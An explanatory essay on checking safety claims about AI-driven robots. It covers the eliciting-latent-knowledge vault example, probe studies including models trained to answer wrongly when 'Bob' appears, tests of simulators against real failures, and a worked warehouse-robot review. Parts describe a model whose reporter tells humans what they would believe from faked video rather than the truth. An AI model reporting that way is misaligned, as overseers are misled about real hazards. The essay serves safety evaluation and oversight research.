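In one example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The predicted video would then show a diamond, but the system's latent state may represent the theft, since this helps it predict later events. To find out what the latent state contains, the owners use human-labelled cases to train a *reporter*, a network that reads the latent state and answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?"

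Those labels could fit either a reporter that translates what the latent state represents or one that predicts what a person watching the video would answer. The two give the same answers unless the video has been faked, which is when the owners most need a correct answer.

Training on the labels may even favour the wrong reporter. Suppose people label 10,000 cases by watching the video, and it is faked in ten of them. A reporter that predicts what the viewers would say matches all 10,000 labels, while one that reports the true state mismatches ten and so has a higher training loss. Collecting more labels in the same way wouldn't fix this.

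An independent instrument, such as a scale under the diamond, would supply correct labels for the faked videos. A probe trained on enough of them could succeed only if the latent state distinguishes a theft from a normal day. Kim and colleagues likewise used infrared labels for the hot wax. Without such an instrument, a tester cannot tell whether the model has lost the information about the hazard or merely fails to report it. If the information is still there, the remedy is better labels or a better way to train the reporter, rather than a new encoder.

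Researchers have since tested parts of the problem on language models. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched a model's internal activations, without using human labels, for a feature that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the same condition, so satisfying it does not show that a feature represents truth.

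In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Simple probes trained on correct labels still recovered the right answers, even on questions harder than those used to train the probes. Roger and colleagues (2023) built test sets in which every measurement looks good but the outcome may be bad. Their detection methods beat simple baselines on most of the sets but did not solve them. None of these experiments involved a robot, and in all of them the researchers knew the true answers or outcomes.

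Collisions are an easier case than the vault. A robot that hits someone usually leaves evidence, so a designer can collect correct labels. The problem is more serious for harm that nobody observes even afterwards, such as workers' slow exposure to a toxic vapour from a cleaning robot.

### Checking simulated failures against real ones

Some developers test robots inside video world models, which generate the images a robot would see after each of its actions. The simulated robot can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone, but these tests are useful only if it fails in the same situations as a real robot.

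Similar failure rates in a simulator and on a real robot are not enough to support a safety claim. Suppose a tester runs 200 action sequences in the simulator and then on the robot from the same starting positions, with padded dummies in place of people. If 20 sequences fail in each, both failure rates are 10%, but different sequences may have failed.

| | Real failure | Real success |
|---|---|---|
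| Simulator predicts failure | 5 | 15 |
| Simulator predicts success | 15 | 165 |

The simulator missed 15 of the 20 real failures, and three quarters of its warnings are false. The tester can discover this only by running, on the real robot, both the sequences predicted to fail and those predicted to be safe. Repeating only the predicted failures would not reveal the missed ones.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics team, Google DeepMind, 2025) used a video model to predict how well eight versions of a robot policy would perform on five tasks, and compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. It reports that the simulator accurately predicted how the versions compared with one another. The team also used the simulator to search for unsafe behaviour. Ranking policies is useful but easier than predicting individual accidents. A policy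 with twice as many failures as the one in the table above, both in the model and in the real world, would be correctly ranked as worse even if most of the individual predictions were wrong.

The model errors that matter most are those that change a decision. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, defines a *decision-critical error* as one that changes a safety-relevant choice, such as which plan ranks as safest or whether a plan counts as feasible. Its method for detecting these errors is to compare the decisions that result from two models. If only one model represents the person behind the delivery robot's glass door, a planner that penalises collisions may choose a different route with each model, which reveals the error. If both models merge the scenes with and without the person, the planner makes the same choice with each, and the comparison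 reveals no error.

A simulator should not share an encoder or training data with the robot it evaluates, because Wang and colleagues warn that the two can then fail together. A simulator trained only on recordings of aisles without kneeling workers will not generate a kneeling worker, and a policy trained on the same recordings may drive into the first one it meets.

### Six questions and a warehouse robot

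A reviewer who has to judge a model-based safety claim can ask six questions:

1. How do the developers define harm, without referring to the model?
2. Do the sensors register it?
3. Does the latent state keep it?
4. How large is each margin between the model and the real system?
5. For which states and which planner does the claim hold?
6. What real outcome would refute it?

An invented example shows how the answers can leave a safety claim without support. A company sells a robot that carries pallets between racks while people work in the same aisles. It claims that the robot cannot hit a worker, for three reasons: a verifier has proved that the planner can reach no unsafe latent state, the safety filter misses at most 1% of hazards, and the robot has driven 10,000 kilometres in simulation without a collision.

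If the company defines an unsafe state as one that its classifier scores above 0.5, the proof covers only the classifier's scores and doesn't establish that workers are safe. A usable definition would be any contact between a person and the robot or its load, recorded by pressure strips and overhead cameras that the robot doesn't use. The definition includes the load because a pallet can stick out beyond the bumper and hit someone the robot never touches.

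The robot has a laser scanner 20 centimetres above the floor and a front camera that a tall load sometimes blocks. The scanner detects the legs of a standing or kneeling worker but not an arm that reaches through a rack at chest height. When the load blocks the camera, neither sensor detects the arm, and no encoder can recover the missing information. The company should have trained a network on the raw sensor data, with labels from the overhead cameras, and reported separate results for standing, kneeling and reaching workers. If it can report only one overall figure, the reviewer can't tell whether the claim covers people who reach through racks.

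The company can test the latent state by staging pairs of scenes that differ only in whether a worker kneels in the aisle. If the filter gives the same answer to both scenes in every pair, it is not responding to the worker. The reviewer should also ask where the labels came from. If staff labelled the recordings by watching the robot's own front camera, they would have marked a scene safe when an arm was hidden behind the load, and a probe could score perfectly by repeating their mistake.

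Suppose workers must stay at least 0.5 metres from the robot, and the filter keeps the predicted distance at least 1 metre above that limit. The latent-model error accounts for up to 0.4 metres. For standing workers, the fiber defect is 0.3 metres, so the real distance is at least 0.3 metres above the limit. But suppose the encoder gives the same latent state to an aisle that is clear for 4 metres and to one with a kneeling worker 1 metre away. If the clear aisle is the reference state, the defect is at least 3 metres, and the guaranteed distance is at least 2.4 metres below the limit. That is a negative distance, so the bound rules out nothing. A company that reports only the 0.4-metre model error omits the fiber defect, which is the larger error in this case.

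The company should describe the hazards it used to measure the 1% miss rate. If it collected them while a person drove the robot, they may not resemble the hazards the planner produces, because planning can favor actions that the filter wrongly accepts as safe. The reviewer should ask which planner version, aisles, floor conditions and speed limit the claim covers, and what keeps the robot within those conditions. For example, a speed limit stated only in the manual is an assumption unless a speed limiter enforces it. The company should also report how many deliveries the robot completes, because a robot that never moves would satisfy the same claim.

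The 10,000 simulated kilometres do not test whether the robot is safe around kneeling workers if the simulator never generates one. Real driving may also be weak evidence. If the robot met a worker in its path only 12 times and never hit one, its collision rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. About 300 staged encounters with dummies, all without contact, would rule out a rate above 1%. If the company divides them equally between standing, kneeling and reaching dummies, the 100 encounters for each posture would rule out only rates above about 3%.

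The company must also say in advance which contacts would count against the claim. Otherwise it can dismiss every accident by saying the floor was too wet or the worker too close to the rack, and no accident could prove the claim wrong. It should also keep the sensor data and predictions from each run. Wang and colleagues assign a failure to the earliest stage that went wrong, and caution that a collision alone doesn't identify that stage.

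A proposed template for stating such claims has fields for the operating conditions and software version, what the method changes, how the developers measured it, and the deepest consequence they demonstrated. A claim with an empty field counts as incomplete. After good tests, the company's claim might read: "On dry floors in aisles 1 to 12, at up to 1.5 metres per second and with software version 4.2, the filter prevented contact in all 300 staged encounters with standing, kneeling and reaching dummies, when the planner chose the route." This is narrower than "cannot hit a worker", but the staged runs are evidence about actual behaviour, whereas the original proof was evidence only about the model.

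Judging sustained use also requires knowing how often the filter intervenes, how quickly the robot recovers and whether an update makes performance worse. If version 4.3 contains a retrained encoder, that encoder may again map an aisle with a kneeling worker to the same latent state as an empty aisle. The company therefore has to repeat the paired scenes, recompute the margins and recalibrate the filter before it can make the same claim.
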